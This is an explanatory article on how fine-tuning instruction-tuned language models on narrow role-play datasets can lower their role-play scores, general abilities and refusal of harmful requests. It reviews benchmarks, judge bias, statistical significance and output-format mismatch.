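# Why fine-tuning instruction-tuned language models on narrow role-play data can reduce their general performance

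## What role-play fine-tuning is and what can get worse

Role-play fine-tuning means training a language model further on dialogues in which it speaks as a character. Developers of games, companion apps and interactive fiction use it to make a general chat model better at keeping to a character's voice, getting the character's past right and staying in the scene. The training usually helps on material that resembles the training data, but it can make the model worse at other tasks, and sometimes at role-play itself.

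In *AdaMARP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (January 2026) found that fine-tuning on any of three published role-play datasets lowered a chat model's role-play score. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 8.37 out of 10 for playing characters in simulated scenes, as judged by a second language model. Its score fell to 6.61 after training on Beyond Dialogue, 6.88 after Crab and 8.15 after CoSER. The team attributed the drops to differences between the training data and the test in format, in who speaks to whom and in the situations covered, but did not test the three separately.

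### From base model to instruction-tuned model

Language models first go through pre-training, in which they learn to continue text from a very large corpus. The resulting base model may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, since both are plausible text. Further training on example requests and good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and holds a conversation. This training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the example responses, and often continues with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

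The SFT stage normally uses a broad mixture of data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, lists mathematics, code, science, tool use, software engineering, multi-turn dialogue, knowledge questions, creative writing, safety, instruction following and role-play. An instruction-tuned model may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of role-play, alongside many other kinds of data. Role-play fine-tuning continues the training on role-play data alone.

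The starting checkpoint is the exact model from which a training run begins. It may be a base model or an instruction-tuned one, and papers often call either of them "the base", so readers have to check which kind was used. An instruction-tuned model has more abilities that fine-tuning can weaken, such as following instructions.

Instruction tuning also accustoms the model to a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for the start and end of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's turn and the model's turn. The template in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also has set places for a list of available tools and for private reasoning, and an empty reasoning block switches the model to answering directly. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to fit the new data into some template. In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) wrote a simple one for LLaMA, a base model,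 with three labelled parts: an instruction with the role's name, description and catchphrases, then the user's input, then the response.

### What a training example contains

A role-play training example has up to four parts. The profile describes the character, the scene gives the place and situation, and the history holds the conversation so far. The target response is what the character says next.

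Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate 20,000 character profiles for *OpenCharacter*. One describes Eleanor Whitfield, a 42-year-old writer from Portland, Oregon, who wears rectangular glasses, looks scholarly and has travelled for two decades. When a user asks whether brain cells can move, the target response opens with "Ah, what a fascinating inquiry!" and then explains how glial cells migrate. This example has no scene or third person. Other datasets add both, and some also include the character's thoughts and actions.

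### What the training objective rewards

Let *C* be the profile, *s* the scene, *h* the history and *y* the target response, made up of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words). The SFT loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid C, s, h, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> for the response tokens before position *t*. Training adjusts the weights to make this number smaller across all the examples. The profile, scene and history serve only as context, and the model gets no credit for predicting them.

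Suppose the target response is "What a fascinating question!" and the starting checkpoint gives its five tokens the invented probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. The loss is the sum of their negative logarithms, about 5.5, and "fascinating", the least likely token, contributes the most. At each position, the update raises the target token's score in proportion to how far its probability falls short of 1, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The update is therefore largest at "fascinating". If the probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss drops to about 1.6.

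The formula doesn't measure whether the line is in character. "They wander more than you would think" might suit Eleanor just as well, but training makes "What" more likely as the first word, which makes a line starting with "They" less likely. The training favors good acting only if the chosen examples contain it. Short examples also teach the model to stop early, because the marker that ends a turn normally counts as one of the response tokens.

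The formula also doesn't measure behavior outside the dataset, such as how the model solves an equation, calls a tool, declines a dangerous request or handles a third character entering the scene. These behaviors depend on the same weights, so training changes them too, and no term in the loss limits the change. In addition, the model always continues from the dataset's earlier words during training, but in use it continues from what it has just written, so one odd sentence can take it into a context that the training never covered.

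In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured how large this by-product can be in a related setting. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on question-and-answer pairs that taught new facts, with answers of about 30 tokens. On unrelated instruction-following prompts, the typical response shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores on four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. Scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that they scored by the probability the model gives each option. The models seem to have lost mainly the habit of answering at length and in the requested form.

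Those were facts rather than characters, so the loss from role-play training may differ in size or even direction. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from the games laboratory of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes role-play models whose replies became too long as a conversation went on.

Developers change the weights in one of two ways. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the original weights and add a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices, to some of the model's weight matrices. The Kuaishou team chose full fine-tuning because a model trained with LoRA learned dialogue format easily but hardly any knowledge of their fictional world. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, LoRA lost 13.7 points on general benchmarks, compared with 28.1 for full fine-tuning, but it also gained only 5.1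 points on the new facts, compared with 15.2.

### What makes training data narrow

Data are narrow when they cover a small part of the situations in which the model will be used. Role-play data may be narrow because they contain few characters, a single response format, only two speakers, or only short dialogues. Kuaishou's dataset has 25 characters, all from the world of one novel, and every conversation is between one player and one character. Its first version contained only 15-turn dialogues, and the model trained on it deteriorated in conversations of more than ten turns, so the developers regenerated the data with dialogues of 5 to 25 turns.

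A large dataset can still be narrow. RoleBench, the dataset from the RoleLLM work, has 168,093 samples, but they cover 100 characters and each consists of one question and one answer. Xu and colleagues' comparison shows that the three datasets behind the scores at the start of this section differ a good deal.

| Dataset | Characters | Dialogues | Average turns | Scenes with several characters | Parts of a message | Acting score after training (8.37 before) |
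|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Dialogue | 331 | 3,552 | 6.5 | no | speech | 6.61 |
| Crab | 18,424 | 41,631 | 5.0 | no | speech, action | 6.88 |
| CoSER | 17,966 | 29,798 | 13.2 | yes | speech, action, thought, some surroundings | 8.15 |

Crab has more than fifty times as many characters as Beyond Dialogue, but the model trained on it did only slightly better. CoSER has about as many characters as Crab, with longer dialogues that involve more people, and the model trained on it lost far less general performance. This suggests that having many characters is not enough to prevent the loss. The comparison doesn't show which of the other differences mattered, because the datasets also vary in their sources, profiles and writing quality.

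### Three outcomes to keep apart

Reports that fine-tuning "hurt the model" can refer to three different problems. The model may role-play badly when the characters, users or situations differ from those in its training data. It may get worse at general tasks, such as reasoning, following instructions and using tools. It may also become less safe, chiefly by refusing fewer harmful requests.

In *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eleven models on short dialogues in which English-language users talked to characters based on real people. They tested the models with users from five other language backgrounds, with fictional characters, and with dialogues of eight turns instead of four. Three language models compared each reply with a reference answer. The fine-tuned models won less often the further a condition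 was from the training data, and unfamiliar users posed the greatest risk. Because these results compare conditions, a model that does worse with unfamiliar users than with familiar ones may still do better with both than its starting checkpoint did. Xu and colleagues' figures are more worrying because they compare the fine-tuned model with the model it came from.

The evidence on general ability is mixed. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to side with a character's values in moral dilemmas. Its accuracy went from 89.8% to 90.0% on grade-school mathematics and from 71.5% to 70.6% on MMLU. The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common falsehoods, from 65.6% to 62.6%. MMLU changed little even in Shi and colleagues' badly damaged models, so the steady mathematics score is more reassuring than the small change in MMLU. Kuaishou's starting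 checkpoint, Qwen3-8B, lost half of its score on a tool-calling benchmark. Lai and colleagues did not test tool calling, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Safety can also get better or worse. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each on one RoleBench character. The average role-play score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. In a smaller test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten characters, the role-play score rose from 18.84 to 26.44 and refusals fell from 94.31% to 81.31%. In Kuaishou's tests, however, the score for refusing adversarial requests rose from 42.49 to 73.51 after SFT.

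The contents of the two datasets may explain much of this difference. Kuaishou's developers had their simulated users occasionally attack the characters, and a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the characters' replies. RoleBench's developers, by contrast, cleaned their data by deleting every response in which the model declined to answer. That probably affected refusals, though neither team tested it.

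Kuaishou's model shows that a single training run can improve some of the three outcomes and worsen another. Its score for staying in character on general role-play rose slightly, from 85.30 to 86.21, and it refused more adversarial requests than before. But the same run halved its tool-calling score, a loss that testing only role-play would have missed.

### An early case: film scripts

The problem appeared as early as the 2023 RoleLLM study, in which Wang and colleagues included a model trained directly on dialogue from film and television scripts. They scored models with Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. The average score was 16.9 for LLaMA without any fine-tuning and 8.1 for the version trained on scripts.

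LLaMA was a base model, but the same study also tested ChatGLM2, which had already gone through instruction tuning. Its average score fell from 40.3 to 17.9 after training on Chinese scripts. All three measures in the average dropped: imitation of the character's style from 39.4 to 14.0, knowledge of the role from 31.0 to 9.1, and accuracy in answering instructions from 50.6 to 30.7. The last measure is closer to a general ability than to role-play skill.

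Wang and colleagues concluded that script data need "denoising". For example, in their sample from a Sherlock Holmes film, one block of narration mixes camera directions, a fight on a staircase and another man's spoken line. Holmes's next line is a remark about a good cigar, which makes sense only to someone who has followed the action. A model trained on such data learns to give replies that have little to do with what was just said.

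Noise is a plausible explanation, but the study did not compare raw scripts with cleaned ones, so it did not isolate the effect of noise. The test also consisted of single questions with tidy answers written by GPT models, and even clean film dialogue would share few words with those answers. Both starting checkpoints improved when the team trained them on RoleBench instead, LLaMA to 36.2 and ChatGLM2 to 45.7. RoleBench has the same question-and-answer format as the test, and GPT models also wrote its answers.

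## Measuring the loss against the starting model

A fine-tuned model's low score does not by itself show that fine-tuning harmed it. The Beyond Dialogue role-play model, which is based on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, scored only 5.61 out of 10 in *AdaMARP*'s tests. The paper did not test Qwen2-7B-Instruct itself, so the model may have been just as weak before fine-tuning. The comparison that began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct avoids this problem because it includes the model's score before fine-tuning.

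### What to hold constant

The two models should also be tested with the same prompt, simulated user and judge, because changing any of these can shift a score as much as the fine-tuning does. Xu and colleagues tested five commercial models with a short system prompt and with a longer one that had more restrictions. With GPT-5-Chat as the judge, the models scored 0.02 to 0.30 points higher on the short prompt. Training on CoSER lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 0.22 points, so changing the prompt between the two tests could hide that loss or double it.

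Changing the judge has a larger effect. GPT-4o-mini's acting earned 8.78 from GPT-5-Chat but 7.65 from Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character, a role-play model from ByteDance. The main results in *AdaMARP* also appear to mix scores from different judges by accident. They list Gemini-2.5-Pro at 8.07, below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 8.37, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the small open model is the better actor. But the Gemini figures are identical to those GPT-4o-mini gave as a judge in an appendix. GPT-5-Chat, the judge for the main results, gave Gemini 9.01.

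Testing every model with the same prompt can still favor one of them. *Crab* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) advises keeping the input in use close to the input in training, since a model that has learned one layout may do badly with another. The short test prompt, for example, contains nearly the same instructions as the training examples in AdaRPSet, the AdaMARP team's own dataset. A single prompt for all models suits a developer whose application already has a fixed prompt. To find out what a model can still do, a tester would also run it with the prompt it was trained with.

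### How AdaptiveBench runs a test

AdaptiveBench, the test behind the AdaMARP scores, simulates whole scenes. It starts from 100 seeds, five for each of 20 themes such as rescue, betrayal and negotiation. Each seed contains an opening scene and a cast of characters, each with a profile and a motive. Three language models then play out the scene. The model under test, called the actor, speaks for every character except the user's. Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character plays the user, and GPT-4o-mini is the scene manager, which directs the story without taking part in it.

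The scene manager first describes the opening scene. At each later step, it chooses one of four actions and gives a reason. It can pick the next speaker, move to a new scene, add a character with a new profile and motive, or end the dialogue. When it picks a speaker, the actor or the simulated user writes that character's next message. A dialogue runs to 20 messages, not counting the manager's, unless the manager ends it early.

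The prompt requires the actor to write four kinds of text: speech, thoughts in square brackets, actions in parentheses, and changes in the surroundings in angle brackets. In one seed, the main character is Amaris Dovent, a glass artist, and the user plays Cassian, a marine biologist who wants to tell her about his affection for her. In one message from the model trained on AdaRPSet, a gull cries outside the window, Amaris's heart stumbles, she sets down a shard of glass, and she asks Cassian to promise that they will handle every detail together.

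The simulated user has instructions to keep the story moving. It must suggest a change if the conversation stays in one place for several turns, and prompt for a new character if none has appeared by the middle of the dialogue. Many of the dialogues should therefore become dynamic scenes. But the manager never changes the scene or adds a character in the four sample dialogues that Xu and colleagues print, all from the Amaris seed, so it would be useful to know how many dialogues did become dynamic.

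GPT-5-Chat then reads the profiles, the motives and the complete dialogue, and gives twelve scores from 0 to 10. It starts each score at 5, for a correct but generic performance, and raises it only where the text gives clear evidence. It scores only the main character's messages. The actor also writes the minor characters' lines, but playing them badly lowers its scores only if the main character's part suffers too.

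The same simulated user can write differently for each model, because it reads the dialogue so far and can pick up the actor's style. Its instructions forbid thoughts in square brackets, but in two of the printed dialogues it starts using square brackets right after the actor does. This copying makes it easy to attribute errors to the wrong model. Xu and colleagues point out three misplaced tags in the dialogue with the CoSER version and treat all three as that model's errors. But two of them, including a breeze described inside the brackets for thoughts, are in Cassian's lines, which the simulated user wrote. GPT-5-Chat has instructions to ignore Cassian's lines when scoring, but it could make the same mistake.

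### The datasets and the training

The three datasets that lowered the score differ from AdaRPSet, which raised it, in several ways at once.

| Dataset | Dialogues | Average length as reported | Who speaks | Parts of a response | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Dialogue | 3,552 | 6.5 turns | two characters, alternating | speech | novels and scripts, mostly Chinese |
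| Crab | 41,631 | 5.0 turns | the character and one main partner | speech, action | novels, plays, films and earlier datasets, in English |
| CoSER | 29,798 | 13.2 turns | several characters | speech, action, thought, some surroundings | books |
| AdaRPSet | 22,425 | 20.1 messages | several characters | speech, action, thought, surroundings | 81 books, plus dialogues by GPT-5-Chat |

The dialogue lengths reported for Crab and AdaRPSet are not directly comparable. He et al. count a question and its reply as one turn, so an average Crab dialogue has about ten messages. Xu et al. count every message in AdaRPSet separately. The apparent fourfold gap in length is therefore only about twofold.

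Beyond Dialogue also differs in language. *BEYOND DIALOGUE* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports 280 characters from Chinese works and 31 from English ones, a total of 311, not the 331 given in the AdaMARP comparison. Xu and colleagues put the number of English dialogues at only about 800. The test dialogues they print are in English, so the model trained on Beyond Dialogue learned from either very little relevant data or a great deal of data in another language.

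Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset the same way. They updated all the weights, made eight passes through the data, and kept the version with the lowest loss on a held-out 5% of the examples. This procedure alone does not explain the damage, since training on AdaRPSet raised the AdaptiveBench score from 8.37 to 8.72.

The amount of training also does not explain why the Beyond Dialogue version lost more general performance than the Crab version. If each dialogue counts as one example, eight passes in batches of 48 come to at most about 560 updates for Beyond Dialogue and 6,600 for Crab. The team could not have detected the problem from the held-out examples, because they came from the same dataset as the training examples.

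### Where the scores fell

The twelve scores show how widely the damage spread.

| Sub-score | Before | Beyond Dialogue | Crab | CoSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence (thought, action and speech fit together) | 8.61 | 6.38 | 6.68 | 8.37 |
| Speaking style | 7.70 | 6.02 | 5.70 | 7.52 |
| Fluency and human-likeness | 8.70 | 7.42 | 7.50 | 8.51 |
| Fidelity to identity and profile | 9.03 | 7.52 | 7.45 | 8.97 |
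| Stability of motives and values | 8.35 | 7.10 | 7.34 | 8.37 |
| Environmental awareness (respects the surroundings) | 8.24 | 6.07 | 6.95 | 7.57 |
| Environmental utilization (makes use of the surroundings) | 7.33 | 4.78 | 5.66 | 6.51 |
| Response to what others say and do | 8.81 | 7.48 | 7.45 | 8.69 |
| Awareness of relationships | 7.80 | 6.56 | 6.39 | 7.78 |
| Narrative attractiveness | 7.73 | 5.91 | 6.04 | 7.51 |
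| Stability over time | 8.89 | 7.37 | 7.62 | 8.69 |
| Compliance with instructions | 9.23 | 6.71 | 7.72 | 9.33 |
| **Average** | **8.37** | **6.61** | **6.88** | **8.15** |

After training on Beyond Dialogue or Crab, every sub-score dropped by at least one point, including those for abilities that have little to do with brackets and tags, such as answering what another character has just said. The loss after training on CoSER was smaller and was mainly in the two scores for the surroundings.

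An average can also hide a split between good and bad dialogues. The starting model's compliance scores averaged 9.23 with a standard deviation of 0.72, so most dialogues were close to the average. The Beyond Dialogue version averaged 6.71 with a standard deviation of 2.95, so some of its dialogues must have followed the instructions well while others broke them badly. A developer would want to read the bad ones to find out what went wrong, because a model that sometimes writes the user's lines needs a different fix from one that always leaves out thoughts.

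Xu and colleagues blame three differences, which they call *format mismatch* (training responses lack thoughts and surroundings), *interaction mismatch* (training uses two-party dialogue, but the test uses multi-role scenes) and *distribution mismatch* (training has few changes of scene or cast). They suggest that together these make a model brittle when a scene changes.

The results fit this explanation, but the datasets differ in too many ways to confirm it. For example, none of the three mismatches covers the shortage of English in Beyond Dialogue.

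### How much of the difference could be chance

A different set of 100 seeds would have produced slightly different averages. The standard error estimates how far the difference between two averages would typically vary for this reason. If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of the two models' scores, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> the numbers of dialogues, then

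$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

The CoSER version scores 0.82 points lower than the starting model on environmental utilization, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for a loss that large. The standard deviations are 0.95 for the starting model and 0.83 for the CoSER version, with 100 dialogues each, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.0090 + 0.0069), or about 0.13. The loss is more than six times that. For internal coherence, the standard deviations of 0.99 and 0.66 give a standard error of 0.12. The loss of 0.24 points is only about two standard errors, which is near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

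A threshold of two standard errors is too lenient for a table with twelve scores. If training had changed nothing and the scores varied independently, at least one would still cross the threshold about 46% of the time. The scores tend to rise and fall together, so the actual probability is lower, but a single gap of two standard errors is still weak evidence that training changed anything.

Xu and colleagues give no standard deviation for the overall average, but it cannot be larger than the mean of the twelve separate standard deviations. Given that limit, CoSER's overall loss of 0.22 is at least 1.9 standard errors, so it is probably real but could be small. The overall losses from Beyond Dialogue and Crab are each at least nine standard errors.

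The formula treats the two sets of dialogues as unrelated, although both models played the same seeds. With the score for each dialogue, a tester could subtract one model's score from the other's for each seed. This removes the effect of some seeds being harder than others and usually gives a smaller standard error. These scores would also reveal outliers. A single dialogue with a score of zero can produce a standard deviation of almost 0.9, which is about the size of most of the starting model's standard deviations.

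These calculations don't measure variation between training runs. A second run on the same data, with the examples in a different order, would give a slightly different model. Xu and colleagues report one score for each dataset, and testing the same model on more dialogues would not show how much the score would change with another run. This variation matters much more for a loss of 0.22 points than for one of 1.76, where it matters little.

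The same formula gives the number of dialogues a test needs. If the standard deviation is 0.8 for both models, a tester needs about 250 dialogues per model to detect a true loss of 0.2 points four times out of five at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a loss of 0.5 points takes only about 40. AdaptiveBench's 100 seeds are enough to detect the damage from Beyond Dialogue and Crab but somewhat few for CoSER.

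### Two other tests of the same models

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two tests from other research groups. In CharacterArena, a language model reads two dialogues that began from the same seed and picks the better one. For CharacterBench, the test's developers trained a judge model to score single replies on 13 measures.

| Training data | AdaptiveBench average | Starting model's wins against this version in CharacterArena | CharacterBench average | CharacterBench memory consistency |
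|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.37 | – | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Beyond Dialogue | 6.61 | 93% | 3.43 | 3.63 |
| Crab | 6.88 | 88% | 3.59 | 4.13 |
| CoSER | 8.15 | 77% | 3.54 | 4.06 |
| AdaRPSet | 8.72 | 6% | 3.68 | 4.03 |

The CharacterArena result strengthens the case that CoSER did some harm. If the two models were equally good, the starting model would win about 50 of the 100 comparisons, give or take 5. It won 77, which is more than five times that margin above half. Comparing two dialogues directly can reveal a small but consistent difference that is hard to see in separate scores, where both dialogues may get an 8.

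But CharacterArena is only partly independent of AdaptiveBench, because Xu and colleagues used the same 100 seeds for both. The two tests also reward some of the same qualities. One of CharacterArena's six criteria is immersion, which calls for sensory details and small physical actions, and a model that writes only speech has fewer ways to include them. If the seeds or the required format put the three fine-tuned models at a disadvantage, they would score lower on both tests.

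The losses are much smaller on CharacterBench, which uses its own material. Crab's version averages only 0.05 below the starting model and scores higher than CoSER's version, although it scored far lower than CoSER's on AdaptiveBench. Without standard deviations for CharacterBench, it is unclear whether a gap of 0.05 is meaningful. However, all three fine-tuned models score below the starting model on average, as well as on human-likeness and engagement.

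Memory consistency measures whether a reply agrees with what happened earlier in the conversation, which is important in role-play. It rose by about half a point after training on Crab and by 0.42 after training on CoSER, even though the models' average scores fell. The Crab-trained model's score for keeping to its character's stated attributes also rose, from 4.57 to 4.67, but its score for staying within the character's knowledge fell from 3.53 to 3.11.

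The difference between the tests may come from the length of the task. In CharacterBench the model writes one reply to a conversation someone else has prepared. In AdaptiveBench it continues from its own earlier messages, so a weak early message can make later ones worse. The format may also contribute, because AdaptiveBench requires four kinds of text and most training responses had fewer. The scores do not show which reason matters more.

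### Gains on the datasets' own tests

Beyond Dialogue and Crab both reported that their data improved instruction-tuned models. These results do not contradict the AdaMARP scores, because they came from different starting checkpoints, training recipes and tests.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on role-play dialogues mixed with ordinary chit-chat and exercises in matching lines of dialogue to a character's traits. Before training, they rewrote each profile to fit its dialogue. They tested the model in 300 new scenarios, each a five-turn conversation with GPT-4o, which then judged whether the dialogue showed the traits, style, emotions, relationship and personality in the prompt. The share of dialogues that passed on all five rose from 37.3% to 56.3%, and coherence stayed at 99%.

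The results were much less favorable without the exercises and the rewritten profiles. The share of passing dialogues barely rose, from 37.3% to 38.0%, and coherence fell from 99% to 90%. For another model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, the same simple mixture lowered the pass rate from 39.0% to 34.7% but raised coherence from 74.3% to 86.3%. Whether fine-tuning causes a loss can therefore depend on the recipe and the starting model, even when the role-play dialogues are the same.

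Human raters liked the simple mixture far more than one would expect from these figures. They preferred Qwen2-7B-Instruct to GPT-4o in 38.3% of comparisons before training, 64.0% after training on the simple mixture, and 71.0% after the full recipe. According to Yu and colleagues, the raters found the trained models more natural and the general chat models "mechanical". This is the strongest evidence that a change people would welcome could lower a model's score on an automatic test, though the raters judged short two-party dialogues that did not have to include thoughts or surroundings.

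For Crab, He and colleagues trained a judge model on human ratings and used it to score role-play from 0 to 3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 1.94 to 2.23 after fine-tuning on Crab, with the largest gain in how well it engaged the user. But the 997 test dialogues came from the same collection as the training data, and 124 of their 146 characters also appeared in training. The gain shows that the model learned from Crab, and is only weak evidence that it improved on other kinds of scenes.

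The Crab team also preferred short replies. In one of their examples, priests challenge Socrates to prove that a creator exists. The Crab version of Llama-3-8B replies in 40 tokens, while the starting model uses 256. The team considers the shorter reply livelier and closer to real conversation, but a judge looking for sensory detail and new developments in every message could reasonably prefer the longer one.

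### Doubts about the judging

AdaptiveBench similarly favors models trained on AdaRPSet. Its 100 seeds come from the same batch of synthetic stories as part of AdaRPSet, all written by GPT-5-Chat. GPT-5-Chat also extracted the dialogues from books for the rest of the dataset and judged the test. If it prefers writing that resembles its own, the model trained on that writing will benefit. The size of the advantage is hard to estimate, partly because Xu and colleagues describe a split that leaves 900 synthetic dialogues for training but list 9,900 in their statistics.

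This weakens the claim that AdaRPSet is the best of the four datasets more than the claim that the other three did harm. The starting model never trained on AdaRPSet, so it had no such advantage over the three versions that scored lower. Bias could still affect those comparisons indirectly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes in the polished manner of a chat model, while Beyond Dialogue and much of Crab come from human fiction. A judge that is itself a chat model may score the polished style higher, as the disagreement with Yu and colleagues' human raters would suggest.

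To check the judge, Xu and colleagues had four language models score the same test and found that they ranked the actors in nearly the same order. But the actors were five commercial models and did not include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or any of its fine-tuned versions, so the check cannot show that another judge would find the same losses. The judges also disagreed sharply about compliance. GPT-5-Chat gave GPT-4o-mini's dialogues an average of 9.64, while Gemini-2.5-Pro gave them 7.66, with a standard deviation of 3.40. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are identical under two judges, which looks like a copying error.

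Numerical scores may also be less reliable than answers to multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge 50 cases three times, and measured its agreement with itself on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement averaged 0.42 when the judge gave scores and 0.76 when it reasoned through multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. ChatGPT's scores for emotional expression had almost no correlation with human ratings in a study by He and colleagues. GPT-5-Chat may be more consistent than the older judges these teams used. Random scoring errors would mostly add noise to the AdaptiveBench results and could not easily produce losses as large as those from Beyond Dialogue and Crab, but a consistent preference for one style could.

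Xu and colleagues recruited three human raters as a check. The raters preferred the AdaRPSet version to the starting model in 80% of comparisons, while the language model in CharacterArena, which used different criteria, preferred it in 94%. But the team left the Beyond Dialogue, Crab and CoSER versions out of this study because raters could have recognized each model by the thoughts or surroundings missing from its dialogues. No human rater has therefore confirmed the three losses. Removing everything except speech from all the dialogues would have prevented this recognition and let people judge how well each model speaks in character, whatever format it had learned.

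## Checking for a mismatch in output format

AdaptiveBench requires four kinds of text: speech, thoughts, actions and surroundings. None of the three datasets that lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score includes all four consistently. This format mismatch is easier to check than Xu and colleagues' other two explanations, because a reader can see which parts are missing and two of the twelve sub-scores are about the surroundings.

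### One message in four formats

Suppose Marta, an invented lighthouse keeper, answers a guest who wants to leave on the evening boat. Her answer would have a different format in each dataset.

| Dataset | Parts of the message | Marta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond Dialogue | speech | `The boat won't come tonight.` |
| Crab | speech, action | `(bolts the door) The boat won't come tonight.` |
| CoSER | speech, action, thought | `[He mustn't see the pier] (bolts the door) The boat won't come tonight.` |
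| AdaRPSet | speech, action, thought, surroundings | `<Rain hammers the shutters> [He mustn't see the pier] (bolts the door) The boat won't come tonight.` |

CoSER is a partial case because its scenes include some description of the surroundings. *ACTOR* (2026), which prints excerpts from CoSER's evaluation, mentions environment messages that are separate from the characters' messages. If the training data have the same layout, a model trained on CoSER has often read descriptions of surroundings, such as the rain, but has rarely had to write them while playing a character such as Marta.

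### Why a model drops parts that the prompt requires

Marta's message would start with a description of the surroundings if its first token were an opening angle bracket, with a thought if it were an opening square bracket, and with speech if it were an ordinary word. At this position, as at every other, SFT raises the score of the token in the training example and lowers the scores of the rest.

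Suppose the prompt tells the starting model to include surroundings, and the model gives the angle bracket a probability of 0.30, the square bracket 0.35, the parenthesis 0.15 and an ordinary word 0.20. (These numbers are invented, and the example treats all ordinary words as one token.) The training example is in CoSER's format and begins with a thought, so its first token is a square bracket. With a step size of 1, the square bracket's score rises by 0.65, which is 1 minus its probability, and the angle bracket's score falls by 0.30, which is its probability. Their new probabilities are 0.57 and 0.19. If no response in the dataset contains an angle bracket, no later example pushes its probability back up.

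The same thing happens wherever a description of the surroundings could begin, such as after a thought or at the end of the message. If a message has four such places and the model has a 0.30 probability of starting a description at each, the message has a 76% chance of including at least one. If training lowers the probability to 0.02, the chance falls to 8%.

The test prompt still includes an instruction to describe the surroundings, but this may not be enough to bring the descriptions back. The training and test prompts both contain a profile, a scene and a dialogue, and the model processes them with the same weights, so a habit of leaving out surroundings tends to carry over from training. The effect would be worse if the training prompts included the same instruction, because the model would learn to leave out surroundings even when instructed to describe them. The habit can also strengthen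 during a scene, because the model's earlier messages are part of its input and it tends to continue their pattern.

### Format specialization in other kinds of fine-tuning

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, found an extreme case of this carry-over, which they named format specialization. They took mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, and trained it to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested it on trivia questions, with an example question and answer in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its English-to-German translations were also "True" or "False".

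Accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 17.58% to 0.15%. Accuracy rose from 46.43% to 73.21% on another test of sentence relations, which has the same format as the training task. The model had improved at the kind of judgment it was trained on but had stopped producing other kinds of output.

The team also found that the model learned the format before the task. They shuffled the labels in the training data, which kept the format but made the answers random, and compared the resulting updates with those from the real data. At first the two updates pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps the similarity was about 0.2, and by then the model answered nearly all trivia questions with "True" or "False". Stopping the training early would therefore have preserved little of the model's flexibility.

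To separate the format from the task, Wang and colleagues first trained a soft prompt, a small set of extra input vectors, while keeping the model's weights fixed. They then trained the weights with the soft prompt attached, and removed it before testing the model on other tasks. Trivia accuracy was 17.64%, about the same as before any training, and accuracy on the trained task was 92.78%, slightly better than the 92.06% from ordinary fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that most of the damage came from learning the format. Putting a worked example in every training prompt did not help, and left trivia accuracy at 0.03%.

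Role-play training should have a weaker effect, because its responses vary far more than a choice between two words. The mT5 model had also never learned to follow instructions. The *InstructReplay* study is a closer comparison because it used instruction-tuned models. They stopped writing long answers but did about as well as before on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

### How far a change of template can lower a score

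A model's score can also drop sharply when only the prompt template changes. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie. Their training template required the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. They then tested the model with that template, a standard Qwen template and a blank one.

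| Test | Training template | Qwen template | Blank template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | 99.14 | 62.71 | 41.57 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.20 | 1.80 | 3.20 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.39 | 32.93 | 51.22 |

The weights were the same in all three columns, so the 71-point gap in mathematics cannot be due to forgetting. Some of the gap may come from the grading. The Qwen template specifies a final answer in a box and the training template specifies one between tags, so the grading program may have missed correct answers that were in the wrong place.

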